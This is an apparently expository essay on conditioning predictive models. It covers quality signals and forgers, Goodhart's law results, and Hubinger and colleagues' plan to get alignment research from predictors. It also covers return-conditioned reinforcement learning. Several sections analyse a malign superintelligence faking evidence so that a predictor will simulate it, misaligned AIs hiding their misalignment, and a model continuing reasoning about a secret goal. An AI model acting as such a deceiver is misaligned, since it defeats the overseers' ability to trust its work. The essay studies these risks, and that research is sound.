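Someone described by a prompt with four signals is thus about eight times as likely to be exceptional as someone described with one signal, but less than a quarter as likely as someone described with two. Leaving out the forger, who accounts for one document in a million, raises the probability after four signals from 1.6% to 99.6%.

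Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same rise and fall in other kinds of evidence. They consider a Roman pot that is equally likely to come from Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element in British clay gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. But 1% of pots come from workshops that added the element during manufacture, and these test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. After five positive results in a row, the chance of a British origin peaks at about 95%. After 20, it drops to 62%, because such a long run suggests that the pot came from one of those workshops, and the test can't distinguish their British pots from their Italian ones.

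Gunn and colleagues' other main case is the police line-up. In the experiments they use, witnesses picked out the culprit 52% of the time and an innocent suspect about 13% of the time. They then suppose that a few line-ups are so badly run that 90% of witnesses choose the suspect regardless of guilt. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is this bad, ten witnesses who all agree are weaker evidence of guilt than three who all agree. They connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law that a defendant went free if the judges of the Sanhedrin unanimously found him guilty.

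In the million-document example the posterior eventually falls towards zero, because the forger is never an exceptional author. For the pot it falls only to one half, because the workshops that spoil the test are as often British as Italian. The fall isn't necessarily permanent in either case. Gunn and colleagues point out that if the test could still distinguish spoiled pots even slightly, enough further results would push the probability back up. Similarly, if a forger managed each signal only 15% of the time, enough signals would make an exceptional author more likely than a forger.

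### Better signals, and copied ones

So the number of signals matters less than how often exceptional authors show them compared with everybody else. The next table changes one assumption at a time. In the "reliable signal" column, exceptional authors show each signal 99% of the time. In the last column, a tenth of the ordinary authors who show the first signal copied it from a template that contains all four.

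| Signals | Original example | No forger | Reliable signal | Copied template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Two | 7.4% | 9.1% | 66% | 0.4% |
| Three | 7.3% | 83% | 91% | 0.08% |
| Four | 1.6% | 99.6% | 91% | 0.02% |

With reliable signals, the chance that the author is exceptional hardly falls. These signals rule out the ordinary authors and keep nearly all of the ten exceptional ones, so the chance levels off just below 10 in 11, the share implied by the original numbers of exceptional and forged documents. It would take about 230 such signals to make the forger as likely as an exceptional author. A correct solution to a hard problem that the reader can check is close to a reliable signal, since nearly every exceptional author in the field would produce one. Three endorsements on the title page are not, because most exceptional authors don't bother with them.

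The template weakens the evidence more than the forger does. After one signal there are about 100 copiers among the ordinary authors, and later signals don't rule any of them out because they already have all the signals. If exceptional authors used the template too, and nobody ever added a signal separately, the chance of an exceptional author would stay at 0.2% however many of the signals a prompt contained. Four phrases that always appear together count as one piece of evidence. Examples include a web page's boilerplate and a stock opening that lists an expert's degrees, prizes and years of experience.

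Any alternative author, such as a hoaxer, a novelist or another AI, will have this effect if it reproduces the signals more reliably than genuine authors do. It is disputed which alternatives a real predictor would give significant probability.

### Selecting for a high score

Sometimes the signal is a number, such as a rating, a citation count or a quality score that the developer attached to each training document. A user could condition on a score higher than nearly any in the data. What such an extreme score implies about quality depends on how much of it comes from measurement error.

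Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, treat this as part of the wider subject of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In their basic model, a regulator who cares about a goal G accepts only cases in which a measure M exceeds a threshold, which amounts to conditioning on M. They distinguish this from interfering with the measure, which is an intervention. For example, a teacher who changes the grades severs the connection between grades and learning altogether.

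Conditioning alone can go wrong in two of the four ways that *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* describes. *Regressional* Goodhart arises whenever the measure equals the goal plus noise. A case with a very high score probably has both high quality and lucky noise, so its quality will on average be lower than its score. The paper describes this as unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Extremal* Goodhart arises when selection reaches a region where the relationship between the measure and the goal is different. For example, an anemometer may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so a formula that links its readings to storm damage fails in the worst storms.

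*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat, because one can apply Bayes' rule. An ideal predictor does so automatically. If the score U is the sum of true quality V and an independent error X, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then the expected quality for a given score is half the score. A document with a score of 6 has an expected quality of 3, and the predictor should continue it accordingly. The user gets lower quality than the label indicates, but a higher label still brings better work.

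That reassuring conclusion depends on how large the rare errors are. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a faulty process rated one document in 10,000, and that its errors have a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1.

| Score | Expected quality, all ratings sound | Expected quality, one rating in 10,000 faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.12 |
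| 10 | 5.0 | 0.10 |

The faulty rating process here corresponds to the forger. Faulty ratings make little difference up to a score of about 6. But a score of 8 is so improbable under sound rating that it is about 90 times as likely to be faulty as sound, and it therefore carries almost no information about quality.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove what happens in the limit, as the threshold *t* for the score goes to infinity. Quality and error have to be independent, and quality needs a finite mean. If quality has no upper bound and the error has a light tail, in the sense that

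P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0

then the expected quality of documents that pass the threshold grows without limit. The normal distribution satisfies this condition.

The opposite result needs an error with a heavy tail. Its tail must be subexponential, which means that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them is almost certainly responsible for nearly all of it. The tail of quality must also be lighter than that of error by a sufficient margin:

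tᵖ × P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0 for some p > 1

Under these conditions, the expected quality of the selected documents returns to the average for all documents. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. With such a heavy tail, an error of *t* is hardly less probable than an error of *t* − 3, so good documents have almost no advantage over mediocre ones in reaching the threshold. In the die example, all the throws contributed to a slightly higher average, but with heavy tails a large total most probably comes from a single enormous error.

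These results hold in the limit and can mislead about the range of scores anyone would use. The faulty ratings in the table satisfy the light-tail condition because they are normally distributed, even with a standard deviation of 10. Expected quality therefore grows without bound, by about one point for every 101 points of score, and returns to 2.7 at a score of about 277.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, cover some cases between the extremes by examining the correlation between score and quality among the top scorers. If quality has an upper bound and the error is exponential, expected quality rises and then levels off, so further selection neither helps nor hurts. With normal errors, the correlation weakens very slowly. If the error's standard deviation is a fifth of quality's, the score stays useful until one selects roughly the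 top four documents in a million. A power-law error with a thicker tail than quality can make the correlation among top scorers negative, and then a stricter threshold lowers expected quality. For such errors, they suggest that even a correlation of 0.99 between score and quality may not justify selecting fewer than the top 14%, and that selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

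### When error depends on quality

The least plausible assumption in these results is that error is independent of quality. A forger's documents, for example, have large errors because they lack the quality they signal. Kwa and colleagues doubt that independence holds in practice, and they show that it is hard to relax. In their example, quality is normal with standard deviation 1, and the error has standard deviation 2 for documents of middling quality (between −1 and 1) and is zero for all others. The score is unbiased at every level of quality and the error has a light tail, but nearly every extreme score still belongs to a middling document, because an error large enough to produce a score of 8 is much more likely than a quality of 8. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of expected quality as 0. A direct calculation gives 1, because the better middling documents need less error to reach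 a given score, but under either value, selecting for ever higher scores still yields middling documents.

Not every dependence is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let quality and error be jointly normal, with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*. For a high threshold *m* the expected quality is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

which keeps growing with *m* as long as quality varies more than error does. In another of their examples, where documents of low quality tend to have the largest errors and those errors have a heavy tail, expected quality falls to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a still worse case. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of quality, but its tail is thickest for the worst documents, and selection drives expected quality to minus infinity.

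Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, which are networks trained to rate text as human judges would. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used one of the two to score 16,000 passages written by a chat model. The scores for the written passages looked approximately normal. For the random tokens, one model's scores also looked approximately normal, and the other's were ambiguous. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, but the distribution of scores doesn't show whether the errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that they do, because earlier experiments had found that optimizing hard for small reward models' scores lowers true quality, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality.

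### What a network can learn from five documents

Everything so far concerns exact conditional distributions, but a trained network has to estimate them from data, and the million-document collection has few examples where the posterior becomes interesting. About a thousand documents carry the first signal, but only about five carry two, and the forger's is probably the only one with three. The chance that any of the ten exceptional authors shows the first two signals is only 34%, so a network that estimated probabilities by counting documents would usually put the 7.4% posterior at zero.

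Networks generalise from common contexts to rare ones, so they can overestimate or underestimate the chance that the author is exceptional. One network might learn how strongly each signal favours exceptional authors over ordinary ones and multiply these factors together. It would then put the chance at 83% after three signals and 99.6% after four, which would be right if there were no forger. The correct figures are 7.3% and 1.6%. Another network might memorise the forger's document and put the chance at zero after three signals. Manheim and Garrabrant call the first mistake model insufficiency, in which a simplified relationship fits well where observations are plentiful, but selection then moves to a region where the omitted terms matter.

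Training does little to correct such mistakes. Suppose that every document ends by revealing whether its author was exceptional. A network that predicts 83% after three signals, when the true probability is 7.3%, incurs about two bits of extra loss on average each time this situation arises. Because that happens only about once in a million documents, fixing the error would reduce the average loss by about two millionths of a bit per document. The argument that training should find any easy gain in calibration is therefore much weaker for contexts this rare than for common questions.

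Hubinger and colleagues accept that a gap between perfect and actual predictors will affect any practical use of these models. They also warn that if we know only that a model was trained to predict, its behaviour outside the training distribution could be arbitrary. Predicting that behaviour takes a theory of how the network generalises, which Bayes' rule doesn't provide.

More data would narrow the gap, though not always to the user's benefit. A billion documents in the same proportions would include 1,000 forgeries, about 80 exceptional documents with three signals, and 16 with four. That may be enough for a network to learn the true figures. A network that did so would continue a four-signal prompt as an exceptional author 1.6% of the time, whereas the cruder network that multiplied its factors would have done so almost always.

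## The argument over which author a strong predictor would infer

In the million-document example, one forger was enough to make three or four signals of quality unreliable. Researchers disagree about who would play the forger's role for a real predictor. The dispute matters most for a plan to obtain AI alignment research from predictive models, because the plan requires documents that nobody has written yet.

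### Research from a predicted human

Hubinger and colleagues proposed conditioning a strong predictor on observations that make excellent human research likely, then reading the research it predicts. A user might show the model a researcher starting a project and ask for an observation from a year later, so that the model has to predict the year's work. The predicted authors should be humans with no powerful AI around them, since an AI's writing might be unsafe to read. At best, the plan would produce what a group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in, say, five years. Hubinger and colleagues hoped this would be enough to help align the next, stronger models.

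The idea grew out of the simulator view, which the pseudonymous writer janus set out in 2022. On this view, a model trained only to predict text has no goals of its own. It resembles a law of physics for text, and it can simulate characters with any goals. Jose (2022), in *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, concluded that such a model ranks outcomes by how likely they are, not by how well they serve a purpose. Asked for a great many paperclips, it would describe someone buying them in a shop, whereas a powerful optimiser might turn everything into paperclips. Jose suggested simulating a superhuman alignment researcher.

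In *Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn (2022) wrote a prompt about such a researcher, named Alice, and asked what kind of Alice the model would infer. She might be a capable and helpful researcher, a misaligned AI waiting for an opportunity to act, or an overconfident human who got lucky on the test questions. Including proofs of 132 theorems in the prompt would make the lucky human unlikely. To go beyond known mathematics, Jermyn wrote another prompt in which Alice has solved 47 open problems, and three proof checkers and seven respected researchers have confirmed her solutions. A misaligned Alice could have arranged those confirmations, so Jermyn would begin by asking her for some of the proofs and checking them. Jermyn also tried describing worlds in which a misaligned AI would gain by revealing itself, but conceded that it could still choose to cause harm too subtle for anyone to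 notice.

### Other explanations for an implausibly good document

Suppose the prompt is the opening of a paper that solves alignment. Hubinger and colleagues discuss explanations that a predictor might rate as more likely than a brilliant human author. The text may be a joke or a story, and any conflict between the prompt and how the world works makes that more likely. For instance, a video that subtly violates the laws of physics looks like a scene from an animated film. They consider this a minor problem because further observations can rule out fiction.

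Future dates cause a related problem. A user who wants research from 2050 may get text that someone today would write and date 2050, because a model's training data contains no documents from after its training. Hubinger and colleagues asked text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3.5, whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date, even when nothing in the text tied them to a year. But it could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted a report of success in midterm elections dated to years that have none. Hubinger and colleagues therefore believe only weakly that the model treated articles with future dates as fiction.

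The document might also be a prompt that somebody wrote to extract an answer. Training data contains prompts, so a model may continue a prompt with more prompt text. Disguising a prompt is difficult because some things are much easier to check than to fake. For example, a user might want to set a scene in a future where the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a challenge in cryptography, are public. The user cannot supply those factors, but a model could check any proposed factors by multiplying them.

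A capable model might also infer that it wrote earlier text in the context. It would then be predicting its own output, and any continuation would count as correct, so accuracy would no longer constrain what it writes. (In the game with the prize and the frog, the model made the opposite mistake and treated its own choice as an expert's.) Hubinger and colleagues expect companies to deal with both problems for commercial reasons, since a model that only lengthens prompts or predicts itself is useless.

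They worry most that the predictor will infer that another AI wrote the document. Given the title "The future of AI", text-davinci-002 produced a bland article that ended by saying an AI writer had written it. When the byline came at the start instead, the model filled in "Sophia". The article itself may have changed the model's prediction of the author, or perhaps only AI authors put such a byline at the end. The model's training as an assistant may also have made it more likely to mention AI, so this anecdote is only suggestive.

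### From chess to the Riemann hypothesis

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with chess. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game was most likely played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game had almost certainly come from a computer. The likely author could differ even if the moves were identical, because the population of possible players had changed. Asking for a stronger game therefore makes a human author more likely up to the level of the best humans, and less likely beyond it.

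Mathematics now has a comparable case. In November 2026, Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reported that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and had released it. Alpöge guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

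A predictor whose training data includes this event should predict that an AI, or a person working with one, will produce the next proof of a conjecture that old. The inference is still weaker than in chess. Mathematicians still prove theorems, so a paper that is merely very good could have either kind of author, and a famous proof dated 1995 still indicates a human. A model whose data ends before November 2026 would have to extrapolate. No one has fully solved alignment, so the predictor has to predict who would do so first. This event makes an AI more likely there too, but no one knows by how much.

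The Riemann hypothesis also suggests a limit on what the plan can achieve. Mathematicians have failed to settle it for 167 years, so it is doubtful that a capable group would have done so in five good years. In mathematics, at least, a user who asks a model to predict only human authors probably gives up some of what the best models can do.

An AI author is not necessarily dangerous; a chess engine, for example, does not try to manipulate anyone. The argument also requires that the AI be misaligned and gain from misleading its readers. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a good predictor gives such an AI some probability even if the training data contains none. An achievement that humans could hardly manage raises that probability, but it raises the probability of an equally capable and honest AI by the same factor. The odds between the two therefore do not change, just as a grand title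 left the odds between solving alignment and announcing a solution at 1 to 99. The Riemann proof is a well-documented case of an AI doing superb work correctly, but it is weak evidence about work that no computer can check.

If predicting such authors is safe only in a world where misaligned AIs are unlikely anyway, the plan does not lower the overall risk. Hubinger and colleagues accept this and conclude that the user must find conditions under which a deceiver is less likely than otherwise.

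### A floor under improbable conditions

They also argue that there is a limit to how far any condition can help. Let *p* be the probability the predictor gives to a malign superintelligence existing already. Let *s* be the probability of the user's observation if there is such a deceiver, and *q* its probability if there is not. Bayes' rule gives

P(deceiver | observation) = *p* × *s* / [*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *q*]

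Hubinger and colleagues assume that the deceiver can fake whatever the user conditions on, which sets *s* to about 1. The denominator cannot exceed 1, so no condition can lower the deceiver's probability below its prior, *p*. Once *q* falls below about *p*, a deceiver becomes the more likely explanation. The table uses an invented prior of one in a thousand.

| Chance of the observation without a deceiver | Posterior if a deceiver always fakes it | Posterior if a deceiver fakes it 1% of the time |
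|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 1% |
| 0.001% | 99% | 50% |

In the top right cell, the deceiver's probability has fallen to a tenth of its prior, so the floor depends on *s*. But *s* cannot be near 1 for every observation. Any particular page of ordinary prose is far less probable than any reasonable *p*, but a predictor need not attribute every page to a superintelligence, because a superintelligence would have no reason to write that page either. A deceiver also cannot stage two incompatible histories. For *s* to be close to 1, the deceiver must foresee what the user will type, want to reach this user through a predictor, and be able to arrange the evidence.

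Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a note that a smaller *s* lowers the floor accordingly. The ratio of *s* to *q* is what matters, and arbitrary details cancel out of it. This leaves the narrower claim that conditions are dangerous when humans would hardly ever produce them and a deceiver would supply them on purpose. Unfortunately, a complete solution to alignment fits that description, so the narrower claim still covers the prompts the plan most needs.

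The user doesn't know *p* or *q* either, since both are the predictor's estimates. Uncertainty about what rival laboratories have built in secret could make *p* high. A model with a detailed understanding of international politics might assign a much lower probability to nuclear war than the user does, which would make a prompt describing one riskier than it looks. However, Hubinger and colleagues note that the predictor might explain an early solution to alignment by inferring that the field is simply further along. This would raise *q* and limit how strange the predictions get.

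The discussion under *Conditioning Generative Models* shows how hard these quantities are to judge. One of Jermyn's prompts describes a world that bans research on machine-learning capabilities in 2000, treats chips with more than 10,000 transistors as controlled substances and spends 2% of its GDP on alignment. In the year 4000, researchers publish a textbook with the solution. A commenter objected that this history is so unlikely that a better explanation might be a deceptive AI staging it in order to be simulated. The objection rests on the Solomonoff prior, which favours hypotheses that short computer programs can express. Another participant replied that a trained model gets its prior from its data, and asked why an AI's strange performance should be more likely than humans behaving strangely. I find the reply persuasive about the prior, but it doesn't give a value for *s* or *q*.

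Hubinger and colleagues add another floor of the same form. If the predictor gives some probability to its data coming from a simulation, any observation could be the work of whoever runs the simulation. Even a lucky result from a random number generator might then look suspicious. A predictor that assumes its data comes from one physical process, such as the collection of web pages, would avoid this problem. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that any prompt can ensure that a model makes this assumption, and look to methods for inspecting its internals.

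### What a user could do about it

The proposed remedies change different terms of the formula. More observations, such as technical reviews and signed testimonials, work well against jokers and cranks. But a deceiver would supply all of them, so each addition lowers *q* without changing *s*, which makes matters worse. Evidence that nobody can fake avoids this problem. For example, the validity of a computer-checkable proof doesn't depend on its author's motives. Hubinger and colleagues nevertheless expect little from machine-checkable output, because hardly anything people want from a powerful AI can be put in that form, and a person who reads the output might still be manipulated. Lean has since been used successfully on a famous mathematical problem, but nobody has yet expressed the claim that an AI is aligned as a theorem.

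Dates and sources help to distinguish research from parody, and a real future from a pretended one. Hubinger and colleagues propose inserting tags with the web address and date at random points in the training text. These tags would always be accurate during training, so that a user could later supply whichever tag they wanted. How models trained with source labels respond is an empirical question. Even a reliable tag rules out only authors who could not publish at that address, and a superintelligence presumably could publish there.

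Training only on old data has the soundest logic of all the remedies because it lowers *p* itself. A model trained on nothing after, say, 2015 has little evidence that a superintelligence exists. However, it has less text to learn from, the text is older, and the model can predict only forward from that time. Training on everything and then asking about an altered past is less safe. A model with data up to 2022 has overwhelming evidence that no nuclear war took place in 2020, so it might infer that a prompt describing one is fiction or a sign of tampering.

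Another idea is to keep recent data but remove everything an AI wrote, in the hope that the model learns never to predict an AI. A single AI-written text left in the data contradicts that rule, and a superintelligence could get humans to write what it wants. Human and AI writing are also becoming hard to separate for ordinary reasons. The essay *why simulator ais want to be active inference ais* describes a model that finds a good way to explain a formula. Its users learn the explanation and repeat it in papers and blogs, and the next model trains on those. A filter for AI-written text would not remove them, because humans wrote them, even though the explanation came from a model.

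Users could also condition on worlds with less AI, where a war or a solar flare has wrecked the supply of chips. This makes it less likely that someone will build a deceptive AI later, but doesn't remove one that already exists. Predicting only the next few weeks has the same advantage, but humans are much less likely to solve alignment in that time, so *q* falls as well. The prompt could also describe laboratories that have all adopted a safer way of building AI, which would make any AI author more likely to be honest, but the user would need to know a safer way. If the model is certain that the method fails, reports of its success only suggest error or manipulation. Hubinger and colleagues would keep this last approach as a backstop.

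Splitting the task into many short, separate predictions, each of a modest piece of work, keeps *q* high. But the pieces cannot build on each other. A year of research that appears overnight is far less probable than a year of research that takes a year, so feeding one prediction into the next brings the improbability back. Risk can also accumulate across runs. If each run has an independent 1% chance of predicting a deceiver, a hundred runs have a 63% chance of doing so at least once. The risk doesn't accumulate if the model's prediction of the author is in effect already settled and only the user is uncertain about it, because then either all the runs are safe or none are.

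Asking for less is the remedy I would trust most. Hubinger and colleagues suggest trying increasingly improbable conditions and measuring the model's performance at each step. The user stops when performance stops improving, since even less probable conditions would add risk without benefit. This is sensible even if worries about deceptive AIs prove unfounded, because excessive signals of quality also make the predictor more likely to infer that the author is an ordinary forger. The method needs a way to score the work, which alignment research largely lacks. It also gives up on getting anything beyond human ability from a description alone.

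### Whether real models make such inferences

Everything so far assumes a predictor that weighs explanations as an ideal reasoner would. Critics of the simulator view object that it describes a model's output but is too easily read as an account of how the model works. An actor playing a general uses plenty of knowledge that the general lacks, and a model may likewise solve a problem by its own methods and then put the answer in the author's voice. Models can also draw on more facts than any one person knows, so no single human fits everything they can write. Defenders answer that the view was only ever a rule of thumb for base models, in which one works out what probably produced the text and expects the continuation that source would write. Even this rule has exceptions, since a prompt implying that a mathematician has factored an enormous number won't make the model produce the factors.

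Models infer a good deal about where a text comes from. In a comment in *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, janus reports a test of the base version of GPT-4 on two forum comments. The model assigned about 92% probability to the correct author for a comment by the writer gwern, and about 6% for one by the researcher Beth Barnes. Jacob Pfau replied that gwern is a particularly easy case, with more than 11,000 comments on the site LessWrong.

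Both of these authors existed and left a record. The deceiver in the floor argument has left none, so the network must extrapolate, and training does almost nothing to correct its estimates in such rare contexts. It could leave deceivers out of its predictions, or predict them too often because novels and essays about AI risk describe them at length. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips, the stock example from stories of AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that any part of its training rewarded that goal. The deceptive AIs that a present model predicts may therefore be the kind found in novels and essays, which are easier to recognise than the superintelligence of the argument.

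Jose writes loosely of simulating a world that contains a superhuman researcher, as though the user could place one there, which a prompt cannot do. Setting the model's internal representation of the author directly, if it has one, would bypass the rival explanations of who wrote the prompt, but the user would first have to find that representation. Jose thought the gap between text and world would matter little, because alignment research is probably not different in kind from mathematics, which models could already do to some extent. Progress in mathematics supports that argument about ability, but does not show which author a model would infer from a prompt.

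### Prediction after post-training

The most capable models in use are post-trained, and post-training might make the whole argument obsolete. Hubinger and colleagues considered it plausible that training on human ratings amounts to conditioning. They rely on a result by Korbak and colleagues for training that maximises reward minus β times the relative entropy between the new model and the base model. The best possible outcome is

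P(text) ∝ P_base(text) × exp(reward / β)

which is Bayes' rule with the exponential as the likelihood. If this holds in practice, the rival authors return, because a high rating is one more observation. "A very helpful AI" explains it, and so does "an AI pretending to be helpful". In practice, however, such training often makes a model settle on a few well-rewarded answers and neglect others that are just as good, which the formula does not predict.

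More recent evidence suggests that post-trained models are still predictors, but with additions. Marks and colleagues cite a comparison in which fewer than 1% of a model's internal features were new after post-training. Yet when they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of instructions for making anthrax, outside any conversation, it always changed the subject. A pure predictor would have continued the instructions. In their account, post-training mostly selects and refines a character. They found this account no less useful during 2025, even though post-training grew substantially that year, but they think a much larger increase could make it less useful.

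Hubinger (2025) revisits several of these claims in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Models trained purely to predict have remained predictors as they grew, and Hubinger now puts the chance that such training alone produces a catastrophically misaligned model at 1–5%, down from 5–10%. Hubinger also gives a new version of the chess argument. A weak model is bad at imitating a superintelligence, so reward favours characters drawn from fiction about AI. As the model improves, reward begins to favour characters based on the model's best guess at how real superintelligences behave, and the misaligned ones would hide their misalignment much better.

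Hubinger is more worried that rewarding models for results in long tasks, such as running a company, might turn them into agents with goals of their own. Such a model would no longer be choosing among authors, so describing an author would be the wrong tool. The essay gives this development a 20–25% chance of causing catastrophe, as estimated in early 2024. In late 2025 Hubinger thought that developers had done little training of this kind but were clearly moving towards it.

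## Decision problems: what happens when a model is conditioned on success

Games and control tasks end with a score, so researchers can use them to test directly what happens when a user asks a predictor for excellent work. They condition a model on a high score, called the return, which is the total reward collected in one run, and measure how well the model performs. The return serves the same purpose as the word "expert" in a prompt, but it is more reliable. Every recorded run earned its return, so if conditioning on a high return still fails, false labels cannot be the reason.

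### From recorded runs to a requested return

Conventional reinforcement learning often estimates how much reward each action leads to and favours the actions with the highest estimates. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed making reward an input instead. The model receives a command such as "get so much reward within so much time" and learns which actions fit it. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019) proposed a similar method at about the same time. It points out that a model can learn from every run, because even a mediocre run that is a bad example of how to play well is a perfect example of how to get a mediocre return.

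Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, then used the network design behind language models, which makes the task very similar to predicting text:

1. Record runs by players of any quality, as sequences of states, actions and rewards.
2. Label each step with the reward that the run went on to collect from there.
3. Train the network to predict each action from the labels, states and actions so far.
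4. To use the network, enter a high return and the starting state and let it choose an action. Subtract any reward it receives from the target, and repeat until the run ends.

With unlimited data, a model trained to predict actions from the state and the return learns

P(action | state, return) = P(action | state) × P(return | state, action) / P(return | state)

which is Bayes' rule again. The recorded players' habits are the prior, and the return is the evidence.

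Early results were good on simulated running and hopping robots, where the model of Chen and colleagues averaged 74.7 points on a scale that sets an expert's score at 100. Plain imitation of all the runs averaged 46.4, and conservative Q-learning, a strong conventional method, averaged 63.9. Results on Atari games were less even. On Qbert, the model scored 15 and conservative Q-learning scored 104. Imitating only the best runs often worked about as well as conditioning, which suggests that a high target mostly makes the model copy the better players. These tasks involve almost no chance, since the same actions from the same position nearly always have the same result.

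### A gamble and a sure thing

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example with three actions, which the recorded players chose equally often. The first always returns 1. The second is a gamble that returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5 because of its losses the other half. The third is a gamble that never returns exactly 1.

Suppose a user asks for a return of 1. Of the recorded runs with that return, two thirds took the sure thing and one third gambled and won. The model therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average return is

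2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

The runs with a return of 1 exclude every run in which the agent gambled and lost. More data would not fix this, because the model already has the proportions right.

Ortega and colleagues remark that choosing a goal is itself an action, so conditioning on the goal produces the same kind of delusion as the game with the prize and the frog. The return depends on both the action and luck, so an observed return of 1 is evidence about both. For example, a player who gambled and got 1 must have been lucky. A user's request for a return of 1 is not evidence about luck, but the model chooses actions as if good luck had already occurred.

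Treating the request as do(return = 1) would be no better. The action comes before the return, so setting the return would not affect the action, and the model would predict what the recorded players usually did. The user needs to know how likely each action is to produce a return of 1 if someone takes it.

| | Sure thing | Gamble that can return 1 | Other gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all recorded runs | 33% | 33% | 33% |
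| Share of runs that returned 1 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Model's choice under do(return = 1) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Chance that the action returns 1 | 100% | 50% | 0% |

As in the prize and frog examples, the delusion would disappear if the model were given the hidden fact in advance, here whether the gamble would win.

Paster and colleagues also tested two larger tasks. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it sometimes fails to put a piece in the rightmost column when it should. Half the recorded games come from a near-perfect player, and half from a gambler who drops every piece in the rightmost column, hoping the opponent won't block. In a shortened version of the puzzle 2048, new tiles appear at random and the player wins by building a tile worth 128. The best possible average is 1 in every task, and the last column gives results for ESPER, their own remedy.

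| Task | Conditioning on the return | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper's text gives a figure of 0.2 for Connect Four, but its table gives 0.8. A version with a simpler network scored 0.24, which fits the lower figure better. Training on all 5 million recorded steps gave no better results than training on 5% of them.

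In Connect Four, conditioning on a win can also lead a model to imitate the weaker player. If the near-perfect player won every game and the gambler won one in five, a sixth of the recorded wins would be the gambler's. The model would therefore sometimes open like the gambler. It would then treat its own opening as evidence that the gambler was playing, and carry on in the same column.

### When a requested return is reliable

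Paster and colleagues prove when a model with unlimited data and a memory of the whole run will reliably reach a goal. It does so exactly when the goal carries no information about what the environment will do:

P(next state | history) = P(next state | history, goal reached)

The gambling example violates this. The gamble wins half the time overall, but every time among the runs that returned 1.

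Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, measure how much chance a task can contain before the method fails. Let ε be the probability that a step has an unusual result, α the share of recorded runs that earn the target return, and H the number of steps, with rewards between 0 and 1. If the target falls by each reward received, the model's average return is below the target by at most

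ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

If the environment is deterministic (ε = 0), the model plays optimally, provided that the user asks for the best achievable return and some recorded runs earned it. A little randomness is enough to make this guarantee useless. In a ten-step run, with one unusual result per thousand steps and 1% of runs earning the target, the bound is 10.2, which is more than the largest possible return.

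Even when outcomes don't depend on chance, the necessary runs may be very rare. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a choice between two routes. On the better route, one action gives a reward of 1 each time, but the recorded players took it only 10% of the time. On the worse route, one action gives a reward of 0.5, and they took it half the time. A moderate return is therefore evidence for the worse route, and only a return too high for the worse route is evidence for the better one. Finding such a run takes on the order of 10^(H/2) recordings when runs last H steps, or ten billion for runs of 20 steps.

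Conventional methods avoid this because they evaluate one action at a time. They can also join the good beginning of one run to the good ending of another, which return-conditioned models generally cannot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists this weakness, along with sensitivity to the chosen target and to the quality of the data. In the tests by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, conventional methods did far better on mazes that required joining parts of different runs. Decision Transformer did best at manipulating a pen, where the data was only 25 demonstrations by skilled people.

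### Leaving out the luck

ESPER sorts the recorded runs into groups so that a run's group doesn't help a second network predict what the environment will do next. It then labels each run with the average return of its group. In the gambling example, each group could contain the runs with one particular action. The gamble that sometimes returns 1 would then be labelled −2.5, and a request for 1 would lead only to the action that always returns 1.

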